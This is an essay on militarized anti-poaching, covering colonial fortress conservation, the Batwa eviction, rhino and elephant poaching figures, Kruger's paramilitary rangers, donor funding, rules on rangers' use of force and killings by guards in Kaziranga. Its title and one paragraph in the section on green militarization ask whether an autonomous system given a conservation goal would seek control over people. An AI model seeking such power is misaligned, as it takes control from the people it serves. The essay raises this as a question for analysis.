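# Armed rangers and AI surveillance against poaching, and what they suggest about giving enforcement power to autonomous systems

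## Poaching, protected areas and the people who live beside them

A protected area is land or water, such as a national park, game reserve or tiger reserve, where law restricts human use in order to conserve nature. Protected areas now cover roughly a sixth of the world's land. In a strict reserve nobody may live, hunt, graze cattle or cut wood, while other protected areas have villages inside them and limit only certain uses. Poaching is the illegal killing or taking of wildlife. Since the 1980s, and faster since about 2010, many of the governments and charities that run protected areas in Africa and Asia have responded to it with guards who carry military weapons and with a growing stock of drones, cameras and software.

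Rangers are guards who patrol protected areas. Most work for a state, while others work for private landowners, security companies or charities. Some of the charities are large. Ncube (2026), in *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection, says expert*, reports that the non-profit African Parks manages 24 protected areas in 13 countries, covering more than 20 million hectares, about the size of Senegal.

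Rangers ordinarily have powers like those of police officers, but over a larger area and for fewer offences. The details vary by country, but rangers can usually stop and search people inside the protected area, confiscate weapons, snares and animal parts, and arrest suspects for the police to charge. They may ordinarily shoot only to protect a life, though some countries have gone much further, up to shoot-on-sight orders. Most of their work is more routine. Sheldrick Wildlife Trust's *Anti-Poaching Report* (2026) covers one month, August, of work by the teams the charity runs with the Kenya Wildlife Service. They patrolled 30,578 kilometres, seized 114 kilograms of bushmeat (the meat of wild animals) and made 59 arrests. They also fought fires, helped vets treat animals, rescued orphaned animals and dealt with conflicts between people and wildlife.

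### What counts as poaching

In *Waging a war to save biodiversity*, the political ecologist Rosaleen Duffy (2014) defines poaching as hunting that the state or a private owner does not permit. Defined this way, the term indicates a person's legal position but little about what they were doing or why, so it covers very different people.

Subsistence poachers hunt for food. They usually use snares, which are wire loops that tighten around an animal's neck or leg. Snares set for antelope catch whatever walks into them and can maim lions or gorillas. Commercial poachers hunt animals whose parts sell for high prices, especially rhinos for their horn and elephants for their ivory. They work in organised groups and may carry firearms, GPS devices and mobile phones.

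Commercial hunters supply a chain of brokers, shippers and buyers, with the final markets mostly in East and Southeast Asia. *Holding the Line* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that maps criminal networks, gives the example of Moazu Kromah, whom Ugandan authorities arrested in 2017. Investigators found Kromah and his associates with more than a tonne of ivory, as well as phones and financial records that led to the international buyers. More patrols would not have stopped some of the trade, because it involved no trespassing. Duffy recounts how the Thai businessman Chumlong Lemtongthai paid women to pose as trophy hunters beside rhinos on private South African reserves, so that the horn could leave the country under genuine hunting permits.

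The two kinds of poaching overlap. Logging and mining companies have cut roads into the forests of Central and West Africa, and the same roads carry wild meat to city markets, so a hunter who once fed a household can now supply a trader. People who shoot rhinos are often poor. Duffy describes the poachers who probably cross from Mozambique into South Africa's Kruger National Park as individuals drawn into a global trade for economic reasons, unlike the popular picture of gangs with helicopters.

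People who live beside parks also enter them to collect firewood, thatching grass, honey and medicinal plants. This is an offence in a strictly protected area, although it kills no animals and nobody would ordinarily call it poaching. Simply being inside without a permit is often an offence too. A patrol or camera near the boundary will therefore probably detect many more people carrying wood than rifles, and someone has to decide how to treat each of them.

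### How hunters became poachers

Fortress conservation means protecting nature by excluding the people who live in an area or use it. The boundary is sometimes a fence, but more often it is a line on a map, with a law that makes it a crime for people to keep doing inside it what they have always done.

In much of Africa that law arrived with colonial rule. Britain's Game Laws had gradually stripped poorer people of the right to hunt and kept the sport for landowners, and colonial authorities carried the idea abroad. They often banned snares and traps, which, as Duffy points out, made criminals of people who used them to hunt for food. Europeans went on hunting with rifles. Settlers and officials described their own shooting as sporting and humane and African methods as cruel, a judgement that fitted the racial stereotypes of the time. It was also at odds with the history of British expansion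 into the continent, which hunting for game and ivory had helped to pay for.

Soldiers have run protected areas since the nineteenth century. The United States Army ran Yellowstone, usually counted as the first national park, from 1886 to 1918. In South Africa a British cavalry officer, James Stevenson-Hamilton, took charge in 1902 of the game reserve that later became Kruger. Local people called him Skukuza, a name often translated as "he who sweeps clean" and usually explained by his removal of the people living there. Lunstrum (2014) observes in *Green Militarization* that the army and police remain important recruiting grounds for rangers, because employers think the job requires military discipline and skills. Armies have also done conservation work themselves, often by force, in countries including Guatemala, Colombia, Nepal and Indonesia, and soldiers have evicted residents to create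 or enlarge parks.

In the late 1990s many conservationists favoured community-based schemes over fortress conservation. These schemes give local people a say in managing wildlife and a share of the income from it. According to Duffy, interest in the fortress model revived in the early 2000s, this time with military means. Evictions therefore did not end with colonial rule, and one of the best known took place three decades after independence.

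### The Batwa of Uganda

The Batwa are a people who lived by hunting and by gathering honey and plants in the forests around the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. British officials turned parts of the Ugandan forests into reserves in the 1930s, but many Batwa kept using them. In 1991 the Ugandan government made two of these forests, Bwindi and Mgahinga, into national parks, mainly to protect the mountain gorilla. The gorilla survives in only two small areas, one centred on Bwindi. The government expelled the Batwa who still lived in the forests and barred the rest from hunting and gathering there.

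Compensation favoured people who had cleared fields inside the forest, because they could point to something they had lost. The Batwa had not cleared the forest and held no title to the land, and most received little or nothing. Many ended up as squatters and casual labourers on their neighbours' farms, though a conservation trust later bought small plots for some families. In 2021 Uganda's Constitutional Court found that the eviction had left the Batwa landless and marginalised without adequate compensation, and sent the case to the High Court to work out redress.

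Meanwhile, surveyors counted about 300 gorillas in Bwindi in the late 1990s and 459 in 2018. The counts alone can't separate the effect of removing the Batwa from the effects of veterinary care, regular patrols and tourism money, which also came with the park. But they do show that a park can succeed by its own measure while the people it displaced are still waiting for a remedy thirty years later.

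### How many animals poachers kill

The threat to wildlife is nonetheless real. The table shows how many rhinos poachers killed, with the peak years for comparison. The peak figures come from the International Rhino Foundation's *Rhino Poaching*. The continental figure for 2024 comes from *African and Asian Rhinoceroses* (Ferreira, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the treaty body that governs wildlife trade. The official South African figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the South African Government's *Minister Willie Aucamp on 16% decline in rhino poaching*. The South African figures for 2026 come from *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026), and the Namibian figures come from a report by The Namibian (2026).

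| Rhinos killed by poachers | Peak year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,349 (2015) | 516 | – | – |
| South Africa | 1,215 (2014) | 420 | 352 | 230 (January to August) |
| Kruger National Park | – | 88 | 175 | 114 (January to August) |
| Namibia | – | 91 | 43 | 24 (to late September) |

South Africa's rhino losses in 2025 were 71% below their peak. Part of the fall is because there are fewer rhinos left to shoot. The national population dropped from 20,711 in 2010 to 14,389 in 2024, according to Ncube, then recovered slightly to at least 15,096 at the end of 2025. The national total also doesn't show how poaching moved between parks. Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, in KwaZulu-Natal province, lost 198 rhinos in 2024 and 63 in 2025, while losses in Kruger doubled over the same two years. An African Parks manager whom Ncube interviewed took the contrast as a sign that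 criminal networks move to wherever protection is weakest.

Rhinos breed slowly, so modest losses matter. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that a population holds steady if poachers take 3.5% of it a year, and that growth of 5% a year requires a rate of 1.2% or lower. The rate across Africa in 2024 was about 2.15%, the lowest since 2011. That is a survivable level with little room for recovery. (South Africa reported growth of 4.9% in 2025 with a poaching rate of 2.2%, which is better than those thresholds would suggest. Rhino counts are estimates that officials revise from time to time, so a single year's growth deserves some caution.)

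A few poachers can do enormous damage to the rarest species. Indonesia reported in 2023 that only 76 Javan rhinos remained in the world. Police then established that two poaching groups in one park, Ujung Kulon, had killed as many as 26 between 2019 and 2023, and the minimum population estimate is now 50. A third of the species may have been lost while the official count stayed the same. The people responsible for such animals understandably want more patrols and cameras.

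Nobody has a comparable annual count for elephants, because the populations are larger and carcasses are hard to find in forest. CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, relies on an index instead. When rangers at a monitored site come across a dead elephant they record the probable cause of death, and the index is the share of carcasses that resulted from illegal killing:

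PIKE = illegally killed elephants found ÷ all elephant carcasses found

Africa's PIKE index, the "proportion of illegally killed elephants", peaked in 2011, when poachers killed about 10% of the continent's elephants, according to UN News' *African elephants under continued threat of poaching, warns UN-backed report* (2019). Save the Elephants' *What ‘MIKE’ data is saying about Africa’s elephants* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 elephants killed for ivory between 2010 and 2012. The index has fallen a long way since then, and CITES's *Report on the Implementation of Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025) puts it at 0.39 for 2023 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.44).

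Rangers judged that 283 of the 1,725 African elephant carcasses they reported in 2023 were illegal killings, which is 16%, well below the 39% estimate. The gap seems to come mostly from the statistical model, which does not weight sites by how many elephants live there, so a small site with heavy poaching counts as much as a huge one with little. The index can also fall without any drop in poaching, because natural deaths increase the total number of deaths, and drought killed unusually many elephants in parts of southern Africa in 2023. The estimate also differed widely by region, at 24% for southern Africa and 58% for Central Africa. Central Africa is the main home of the forest elephant, a separate species that declined by more than 86% over the 31 years to 2015, mainly through poaching and habitat loss, according to the IUCN, which assesses extinction risk.

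The evidence for 2026 comes from ivory that police and customs officers have seized. Stiles (2026), in *Is Ivory Trafficking on the Verge of Another Surge?*, lists four very large seizures between March and August: 550 kilograms in Zambia, 504 tusks in Tanzania (probably well over 2,500 kilograms), 1,193 kilograms in Vietnam and 1,756 kilograms in Laos. Seizures rise when trafficking rises but also when policing improves, so they are an ambiguous sign. Experts also disagree about whether this ivory leaked from old stockpiles or came from elephants that poachers killed recently in southern Africa. C4ADS takes the seizures as a warning that the gains of the past decade are at risk now that funding has tightened. C4ADS does anti-trafficking work itself and has an interest in the funding, but its worry is reasonable given how quickly killing rose before 2011.

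### Green militarization

Green militarization is Lunstrum's term for the use of military and paramilitary people, methods, technology and partnerships in conservation. It covers both an army deployed in a national park, as in Kruger, and a civilian ranger service that trains like an infantry unit or flies a surveillance drone obtained through an arms company.

To protect rhinos, an aim few people oppose, governments, charities and companies have acquired the power to watch people, search them, detain them and in some places kill them. They now use software for some of the surveillance. The reasons their power grew largely determine what this history shows about giving the same aim to an autonomous system, meaning a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. If control over people is useful to anyone who wants to protect animals, whatever their history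 or character, a machine with the same goal would have the same reason to seek it. But the power may have grown out of colonial law, a supply of former soldiers and an arms race with criminal gangs, in which case the record is good evidence about those institutions and much weaker evidence about machines.

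## How park guards became armed forces

Kruger National Park is the best-documented case of green militarization, and its rangers resembled soldiers long before the rhino crisis. In the 1980s, well-armed gangs were killing elephants and rhinos in much of Africa, and many governments gave their rangers tougher training, deadlier weapons and wider permission to use them. Lunstrum dates Kruger's paramilitary ranger force, a civilian service that trains and operates along military lines, to this period. In the same decade, South Africa's white-minority government brought the army into the park, building several bases and electrifying stretches of the fence along the Mozambican border to stop anti-apartheid activists and refugees from crossing. Apartheid ended in 1994 and the soldiers eventually withdrew, but the rangers stayed paramilitary.

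### The build-up after 2008

Rhino poaching was rare in South Africa until 2008. *Linking Green Militarization and Critical Military Studies* (Massé, Lunstrum and Holterman, 2017) puts national losses at 13 in 2007 and more than 1,000 in 2013. Rising incomes in Vietnam and China had created many more buyers for horn, which some take as medicine and others display as a sign of wealth. The black-market price reached about $65,000 a kilogram. Criminal syndicates paid the men they sent into the park between $1,000 and $9,000 a kilogram, in a region where few other jobs paid nearly as much.

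Kruger held well over half of the country's rhinos and lost the most to poaching. By the start of October 2012, poachers had killed 258 rhinos there that year, out of 430 nationally, according to SAnews' *430 rhinos poached in SA* (2012). In 2013 they killed 606 in the park.

The army came back first, in 2009, when the government sent soldiers to patrol the country's land borders again under the name Operation Corona. Several hundred of them later worked in Kruger alongside the rangers. The army had its own reasons to want the job. With apartheid over and no enemy at the border, it had become a "military in search of a mission", a phrase Lunstrum takes from two scholars of the South African forces. *An Appraisal of Green Militarization to Protect Rhinoceroses in Kruger National Park* (Jooste and Ferreira, 2018) calls the reassignment of soldiers to rhino protection minimal. It was minimal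 for a national army, but Kruger had fewer than 500 rangers in mid-2013, so several hundred soldiers were a large addition.

Johan Jooste, the first of those two authors, is a retired major general who fought in South Africa's border war of 1966 to 1989. South African National Parks (SANParks), the state agency that runs Kruger, hired him in late 2012 to command its anti-poaching work, and he stayed until 2020. When he accepted the post, he called the poachers' incursions "a declaration of war against South Africa by armed foreign criminals".

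SANParks also recruited 150 more rangers. Jooste and Ferreira say the force has grown from 250 to 400 since 2013, which doesn't quite match other counts, probably because people disagree about which staff are rangers. Many of the new recruits learned to live in the bush for long periods in small groups and to use the dense cover against the poachers. Massé and colleagues, who did fieldwork in South Africa and Mozambique between 2012 and 2016, report that rangers' training included covert operations, ambushes, counter-insurgency and intelligence gathering. They found that rangers now spent the vast majority of their time on anti-poaching, at the expense of other conservation work. Jooste and Ferreira accept that law enforcement came to dominate the working day, but point out that it had always been a central part of the job.

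Arms companies supplied much of the new hardware. Denel, a state-owned manufacturer, lent SANParks a Seeker 2 surveillance drone and declined to release details. The charitable arm of the Paramount Group, Africa's largest private defence company, donated a reconnaissance aircraft with an infrared camera. In July 2016 Milkor gave SANParks grenade launchers, which it planned to use to flush poachers out of the bush for arrest. Lunstrum suspects that the companies gained a larger market and a greener reputation. The motive is hard to prove, but SANParks publicised the donations, and such publicity is useful to an arms manufacturer.

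Intelligence work was the least visible part of the build-up and possibly the most important. A joint operations centre in the park collects information from patrols, sensors and informants and uses it to direct patrols, investigations and arrests. The agencies pool their data on CMORE, a command platform that shows sensors, patrols and incidents on one live map and was developed by a South African state research council. SANParks, a conservation agency, also has its own investigators, and by the end of 2017 it was running a substantial criminal intelligence operation. Jooste and Ferreira report that its investigators then knew of about 7,500 people directly involved in poaching rhinos and elephants in Kruger. Their evidence had helped the police to arrest more than a thousand people since 2012, some of them outside the park.

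The politics had also shifted. The ministers of defence and state security appeared alongside the environment minister when she briefed the press on rhinos in July 2017 (SAnews, *Slight decrease in rhino poaching stats*, 2017).

### Why it happened in Kruger

Lunstrum's explanation, which draws on 50 interviews with SANParks staff and 63 on the Mozambican side of the border, starts with geography. Kruger's entire eastern edge is the border with Mozambique, where most of the poachers came from. At the time, Mozambique had weak wildlife laws and no extradition treaty with South Africa. Rangers and soldiers had to abandon a chase when a poacher crossed the fence, and an investigator told Lunstrum that poachers took advantage of this. The obvious response was to catch poachers before they crossed, which gave the soldiers at the border a role.

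The park is also very hard to watch. It covers almost 2 million hectares, takes two or three days to cross on foot, and in 2013 had roughly one ranger for every 4,000 hectares. In the 1980s, rangers who heard a shot had time to creep up on elephant poachers, because removing tusks is slow and ivory is heavy. Rhino poachers are harder to catch. A skilled poacher can cut off a rhino's horn in a few minutes and, because an average horn weighs about 4 kilograms, run with several in a backpack. Rangers who depend on hearing the shot arrive too late unless they have a helicopter. Aircraft and infrared cameras address this problem fairly directly.

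Lunstrum doesn't think geography alone explains the militarization, since a government with the same border and forest could have spent its money on something else. She gives equal weight to the way officials talked about rhinos and poachers. They described the rhino, which appears on South African banknotes, as part of the nation's heritage, and the poachers as armed foreigners violating the country's sovereignty. This made poaching look like an invasion that called for an army. But many rangers and investigators told Lunstrum that they admired the poachers' tracking skills, understood why a poor man would take the work, and reserved their anger for the syndicates that sent him.

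The last part of the explanation is an arms race. A senior ranger said his colleagues had taken AK-47s, pistols, a hand grenade and a rocket-propelled grenade from poachers, none of which are much use for hunting rhinos. Rangers trained and armed themselves to match, and the poaching teams then did the same. Lunstrum's interviewees also believed that tougher enforcement raised the price of horn, which made poaching more worth the risk. That is plausible, since suppliers facing greater danger will want more money, but Lunstrum offers no price series to test it.

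These explanations are persuasive for Kruger. It is harder to say which cause mattered most, because the evidence comes from one park where all of them were present at once. A small force, a vast area, and fast, armed poachers would have been problems for anyone guarding those rhinos. The other causes were specific to a state with a border to defend and an army with too little to do. Charities and private companies have armed themselves in much the same way without a border to defend, so the political causes probably affected the form militarization took in Kruger more than whether it happened.

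### The danger to rangers

In an interview with Ngwenya in *The green panopticon*, Jooste calls militarization "a professional response to necessity". He says he openly adopted military tactics because his rangers had to be able to stand up to armed poachers every day. The surveillance was supposed to reduce shooting, since rangers who detect a gang early can choose how to approach it and are less likely to stumble into a firefight.

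The threat was real, although the build-up came before rangers had died from it. A SANParks official who trained Kruger's rangers told Lunstrum in 2012 that poachers were increasingly willing to fight, and that the park had not yet lost a ranger to them but would. By 2013 the dead were overwhelmingly suspected poachers, with more than 300 killed in five years by Lunstrum's figures, which SANParks disputes. This imbalance could mean either that the danger to rangers was smaller than Jooste suggests or that the training and weapons were working as he intended.

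Since 2006, the International Ranger Federation has kept a worldwide roll of rangers who died on duty. *Conservation Casualties* (Galliers, Cole and colleagues, 2022) analysed the records up to 2021, which listed 2,351 deaths in 82 countries. It excluded more than 500 deaths from COVID-19, 281 cases where it was unclear whether the ranger was on duty, and 30 suicides, leaving 1,535 deaths, or about 96 a year.

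| Cause of death, 2006–2021 | Rangers | Share of 1,535 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 648 | 42% |
| Vehicle and aircraft accidents | 239 | 16% |
| Attacks by wild animals | 209 | 14% |
| Illness caused by the work | 185 | 12% |
| Drowning, firefighting and other accidents | 254 | 17% |

Homicide was the largest cause of death, at about 40 a year, and almost nine in ten of these killings were in Asia and Africa. The killers included militias and rebels as well as poachers. Virunga National Park, in a war zone in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, has lost more than 200 rangers over its history, including 12 killed by suspected rebels in 2020. Deaths like these are a good argument for arming rangers in Virunga, but a weaker one for arming them in parks without a civil war.

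More than half of the ranger deaths had causes other than violence, including 118 caused by elephants. Galliers and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of rangers had training in basic first aid and about half lacked adequate medical treatment when they needed it. Safer vehicles, first-aid kits and mosquito nets would probably save many lives without militarizing rangers.

Recorded ranger deaths rose from a low of 53 in 2007 to a peak of 155 in 2020. Some of the rise occurred because the federation grew from 38 member associations to more than 100 and so heard about more deaths. The roll for the year to July 2022 had 150 names, according to Re:wild's *Remembering fallen rangers on World Ranger Day* (2022). The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) estimates that at least 150 rangers die on duty every year. In Africa alone, the continent's game rangers' association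 counted 95 deaths in the line of duty between June 2021 and July 2022, the highest on record, according to Nova News.

In July 2022, two men shot and killed Anton Mzimba, head ranger at Timbavati, a private reserve in South Africa, outside his home, allegedly because of his work protecting rhinos. Mongabay's *World Ranger Day* (2026) reports that four years later the police had made no arrests and prosecutors had declined to bring charges on the evidence available. Paramilitary training is of limited use to a ranger attacked at home. A police force that solves murders might have helped Mzimba or deterred the people who ordered the killing.

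Military force has also been a poor defence against corruption. In October 2026 a court convicted Rodney Landela, a former regional ranger in Kruger, of hunting and killing a white rhino together with an animal health technician from the state veterinary service. SAnews' *SANParks welcomes guilty verdict in decade-long rhino poaching case* (2026) notes that the case had been in court for about ten years, so it began in the middle of Jooste's command. Talk of invasion encourages people to look for the enemy at the border, but a senior ranger already works inside the park and knows where the patrols and the rhinos are.

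### Charities, contractors and an army auxiliary

The charity African Parks has about 2,000 rangers. In *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia*, Schramski, Oluka and Ngwenya call them a private army larger than some national ones. The comparison is a little misleading because the rangers cover more than 20 million hectares. That is about one ranger for every 10,000 hectares, well under half the density in Kruger in 2013.

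Under what African Parks calls delegated management, a government hands the charity the running of a park, including law enforcement. The journalist Olivier van Beemen, who has written a book about African Parks, told the three reporters that people often see the arrangement as "a state within the state", because the charity takes on the use of force and the right to detain people, often in a zone around the park as well. African Parks replied that it is not an unaccountable private force, because sovereign governments write the laws its rangers enforce, and that outside bodies take part in every stage of its complaints procedure. In 2025 it acknowledged that abuses had occurred in a park it runs in the Republic of the Congo. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the state writes the laws while the charity recruits, trains, pays and commands the people who enforce them. A government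 that wanted its park back would therefore have to find both the staff and the money.

Private trainers and security companies have less power, and it is less settled. VETPAW, an American group, sends military veterans to work against poachers in Africa. A former special forces sniper led Akashinga, formerly the International Anti-Poaching Foundation, when Massé and colleagues studied it, and the group had an agreement with the Mozambican government to help with anti-poaching next to Kruger. The researchers also name five security firms working in the area, all run and partly staffed by former soldiers, including special forces veterans of apartheid South Africa and of the Israeli military.

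Rosaleen Duffy counts both VETPAW and Akashinga as examples of militarization and objects that no common code of practice governs such groups. VETPAW did not answer Schramski and colleagues, but Akashinga's spokesperson, Erin Mullikin, said that the group takes the criticism seriously, has "intentionally evolved" away from the idea of a war on poaching, and doesn't use counter-insurgency tactics. It still brings in outside specialists, including veterans, for technical training. Her account may well be true, and an organisation can change a great deal in ten years, but outsiders have no shared code to check it against.

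In some countries the army and the wildlife service have more or less merged. Botswana's army has taken over all anti-poaching work for elephants and rhinos. The political scientist Christopher Day describes the Uganda Wildlife Authority as an "auxiliary of the national army", which the government values for regime security as well as conservation. Uganda's budget requests for the financial year that began in July 2026 included about $3 million for a surveillance and rescue helicopter, $8.4 million for electric fences at two parks, and another $3 million to compensate people for harm by wild animals. Bashir Hangi, the authority's spokesman, told Schramski and colleagues that nobody can do conservation today the way people did it fifty years ago. Such technology helps protect animals, and electric fences help protect villagers' crops, but in Uganda it also helps equip a government that has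 held power since 1986.

### Where the money came from

Foreign donors paid for part of this, and the United States was among the largest. Massé and Margulies (2020), in *The geopolitical ecology of conservation*, compiled every overseas grant that the US Fish and Wildlife Service's international programme made between 2002 and 2018. The grants covered 4,142 projects in 106 countries and were worth $301 million. They sorted the projects into nine categories by main purpose, such as habitat management, research or combating wildlife trafficking. Two people separately coded the same tenth of the projects and agreed closely, so the categories seem reliable.

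An increasing share of the money went to stopping poaching and trafficking, and less went to habitats and work with communities. Anti-trafficking projects received more than $100 million. According to Schramski and colleagues, who draw on this research, over 90% of that sum paid for law enforcement and the management of protected areas. In the scheme Massé and Margulies used, that category covers customs officers, detection equipment and support for community reserves, as well as weapons and patrols.

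Massé and Margulies connect the shift to a change in how American politicians talked about poaching. In May 2012 Senator John Kerry opened a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on ivory and linked the trade to failed states and the funding of terrorism. That November Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, called wildlife trafficking a national security issue. Later research found little support for the link to terrorism, but by then poaching was already on the security agenda. Some of the money would surely have moved anyway, because poachers were killing far more elephants and rhinos in those years and an agency that exists to conserve such animals would want to respond. The grant records alone can't separate the effect of the security argument from that of the poaching, but Massé and Margulies also interviewed officials and grantees, whose accounts suggest that the argument mattered.

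The pattern continued in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, when the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service committed nearly $37 million to 262 projects in 72 countries. Some of the money came from the State Department's bureau for narcotics and law enforcement.

Most of this aid then stopped. In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign development aid. According to bioGraphic's *The Future of Conservation Without U.S. Aid*, his administration had ended more than 80% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, by March, and the agency closed on 1 July. The Fish and Wildlife Service also halted its international grants, and its 2026 budget request included no money for the fund that supports elephants, rhinos and other species abroad.

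The researchers whom Schramski and colleagues interviewed fear that cuts in security funding will make conservation more military. Annette Hübschle, who has studied Kruger for many years, said that good community, welfare and education programmes had lost their funding, which left the focus on "hard power". Francis Massé, co-author of the grants study, pointed out that American money had also supported police and courts, and that parks may now turn to private security companies in their place. It is too early to measure these effects. The cuts have not yet brought a visible rise in rhino poaching in South Africa, where Bega reports 18 fewer killings in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. But the government says that no donor pays for surveillance or military-style work in its national parks, so South Africa may be a poor place to look for the effect.

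### What lasted

Each step in Kruger made the next one easier. Rangers who already had paramilitary training could patrol with soldiers. Joint patrols of rangers, soldiers and police needed a coordinator, and a retired general was a natural choice. His strategy depended on early warning, so it required aircraft, sensors and a centre to receive their data. Once the centre was running, each additional camera or database was cheaper to connect and more useful than the last.

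Officials rarely took the poaching figures as a reason to stop militarizing. Lunstrum observed that while poaching was rising, they responded to each failure with more militarization. When rhino killings in Kruger fell by a third in the first half of 2017, the environment minister warned against claiming victory and asked for more resources, according to SAnews. The minister had a point, since hundreds of rhinos were still dying. But if officials treat both rising and falling poaching as reasons for more enforcement, enforcement will keep growing.

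Lunstrum predicted in 2014 that conservation, once militarized, would stay that way, and cited the Kruger rangers, who had remained a paramilitary force since the 1980s. The army is a partial exception. It left the park because the apartheid state had fallen and the people it was guarding against were now the government, but it returned some fifteen years later.

Other reversals have mostly changed how parks talk about poaching and treat their neighbours. By 2017 many anti-poaching commanders, including Jooste, had stopped talking about a "war", and parks were putting money into nearby villages to win "hearts and minds", another idea from counter-insurgency. Massé and colleagues found that this softer work added to the raids and patrols rather than replacing them. Hübschle sees a marked improvement in how Kruger deals with its neighbours, but no sign that the infrastructure has been dismantled.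 The aid cuts hit the community programmes. Akashinga is the only organisation discussed here that claims to have demilitarized itself.

Soldiers are still in Kruger under Operation Corona, the 2009 border deployment, as the army confirmed to Ngwenya. In July 2026, rangers in the park came upon four suspected rhino poachers, and three of the four escaped after a shootout, according to Scott (2026) in *Three rhino poaching suspects escape arrest at Kruger National Park*.

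## When rangers may shoot, and who has been killed

The usual rule is that rangers may shoot only to protect a life, but several governments have loosened it or made it hard to enforce. Arguments about these policies often confuse four things: self-defence, a wider legal power to use force, an order to shoot on sight, and immunity after a shooting.

Self-defence allows a ranger, like anyone else, to use deadly force against a person who is about to kill or seriously injure someone. A statute can also let officers fire for other purposes, such as stopping a suspect from escaping. A shoot-on-sight order directs rangers to fire on suspected poachers without first attempting an arrest. Legal immunity protects rangers from prosecution after they shoot, either completely or until certain conditions are met, but doesn't authorize the shooting itself.

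Where rangers have immunity, a killing may never lead to a court case, whether or not it was lawful. Villagers and journalists may then see little difference between immunity and an order to shoot, even though the government can truthfully deny giving such an order.

In 1988, President Daniel arap Moi ordered Kenya's rangers to shoot poachers on sight. Zimbabwe's patrols were already killing rhino poachers in the Zambezi valley, and in 1989 its parliament passed a law to indemnify officials for acts done in good faith while suppressing poaching.

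### The international standard

The usual standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. The Principles are not a treaty, so no court can enforce them directly, but they cover all officials with police powers, especially powers of arrest or detention. These officials include state rangers and soldiers who do police work.

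Under Principle 9, officials may use firearms against people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop that person from escaping. Even then, they may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient, and may shoot with intent to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

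Protecting animals or property is not on the list. A poacher running away with a rhino's horn has committed a serious crime, but under the Principles a ranger may not shoot unless the poacher is a danger to someone's life. Principle 8 bars governments from setting this rule aside by declaring an emergency. Some defenders of tougher policies borrow arguments from just war theory, but the laws of war apply only in an armed conflict. They might cover rangers fighting rebels in Virunga, but not rangers chasing poachers in a country at peace.

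Under the Principles, officials must also identify themselves and give a clear warning before shooting, with time for the person to respond, unless doing so would put someone at undue risk or would clearly be pointless. They must get medical help to the wounded and notify relatives as soon as possible. After a death, they must send a detailed report to the authorities responsible for review, and the dead person's dependants must have access to an independent process, including a judicial one. Governments must treat abusive shootings as crimes. Commanders are responsible if they knew, or should have known, about unlawful shootings and did not do all they could to stop them.

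### The Assam notification

Kaziranga National Park lies on the floodplain of the Brahmaputra river in Assam, in north-eastern India. It has about two-thirds of the world's one-horned rhinos. The park's rhino population grew from a few dozen at most in 1905 to about 2,400 in 2015.

Long before the dispute that made the park notorious, the Government of Assam's *Assam Forest Protection Force Act, 1986* (1987) created an armed force for the state's forests and gave its members powers to arrest and search without a warrant and to use firearms. In July 2010, after several years of rising rhino poaching, the state issued a formal order under an existing law that gave forest staff of every rank the protection of section 197 of India's Code of Criminal Procedure. This section prevents courts from trying certain officials for acts done on duty unless the government agrees. Kashyap (2017), in *The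 rhino sleeps tonight*, reports that Assam was the first state to use the provision for wildlife protection, and that no political party objected.

The environmental lawyer Ritwick Dutta, writing in Scroll.in, quotes the main passage. The procedure after a shooting works as follows:

1. An executive magistrate must inquire into every case in which forest staff open fire, whether or not they hit anyone.
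2. The magistrate decides whether the use of the firearm was "unnecessary, unwarranted and excessive".
3. The government examines the magistrate's report and decides whether to accept it.
4. Only if the magistrate finds against the guard and the government accepts the finding may the police open a criminal case or arrest anyone.

Section 197 adds a further hurdle, since the government must also approve the prosecution itself.

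Dutta argues that this immunity is "initial" rather than blanket, and that nothing in the text authorises anyone to shoot on sight. He is right about the text, and the duty to inquire is fairly demanding because it applies even when a bullet hits nobody. M.K. Yadava, a former director of the park, told Kashyap that guards had previously feared the police would arrest them if they used their weapons, and that poachers knew this.

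An executive magistrate in India is an administrative officer of the state rather than a judge, so the government that employs the guard also employs the investigator and decides whether to accept the findings and whether a trial may go ahead. This is far from the independent process in the UN Principles. The process also delays the police, who normally start collecting evidence soon after a killing but here cannot open a case until the magistrate and the government have finished. By then the tall grass has grown back and witnesses may have moved on.

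### Fifty deaths in three years

On 11 February 2017 the BBC broadcast *Killing for Conservation*, a documentary by its South Asia correspondent, Justin Rowlatt. It reported that guards in Kaziranga had killed about 50 people in three years, and that in 2015 they killed more people than poachers killed rhinos.

The numbers were largely undisputed. Malhotra (2017), in *Director Of Kaziranga Rejects Claims Made By BBC*, reports that the director, Satyendra Singh, himself told Rowlatt that 22 people were killed in 2014, 23 in 2015 and 5 in 2016. In *BBC documentary has grossly misrepresented facts, says Kaziranga director Satyendra Singh*, Sehgal (2017) suggested to Singh that 17 rhinos had died in 2015, but Singh put the number at 15. On either count, more people than rhinos died that year, whereas 16 rhinos and 5 people died in 2016.

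Kashyap, covering a longer period, reports that guards killed 60 suspected poachers between 1996 and 2013, or three to four a year, and then about 17 a year from 2014 to 2016. Poaching also increased, from 98 rhinos between 1996 and 2009 to 114 in the next seven years. The yearly poaching rate a little more than doubled, while the yearly number of people killed rose almost fivefold.

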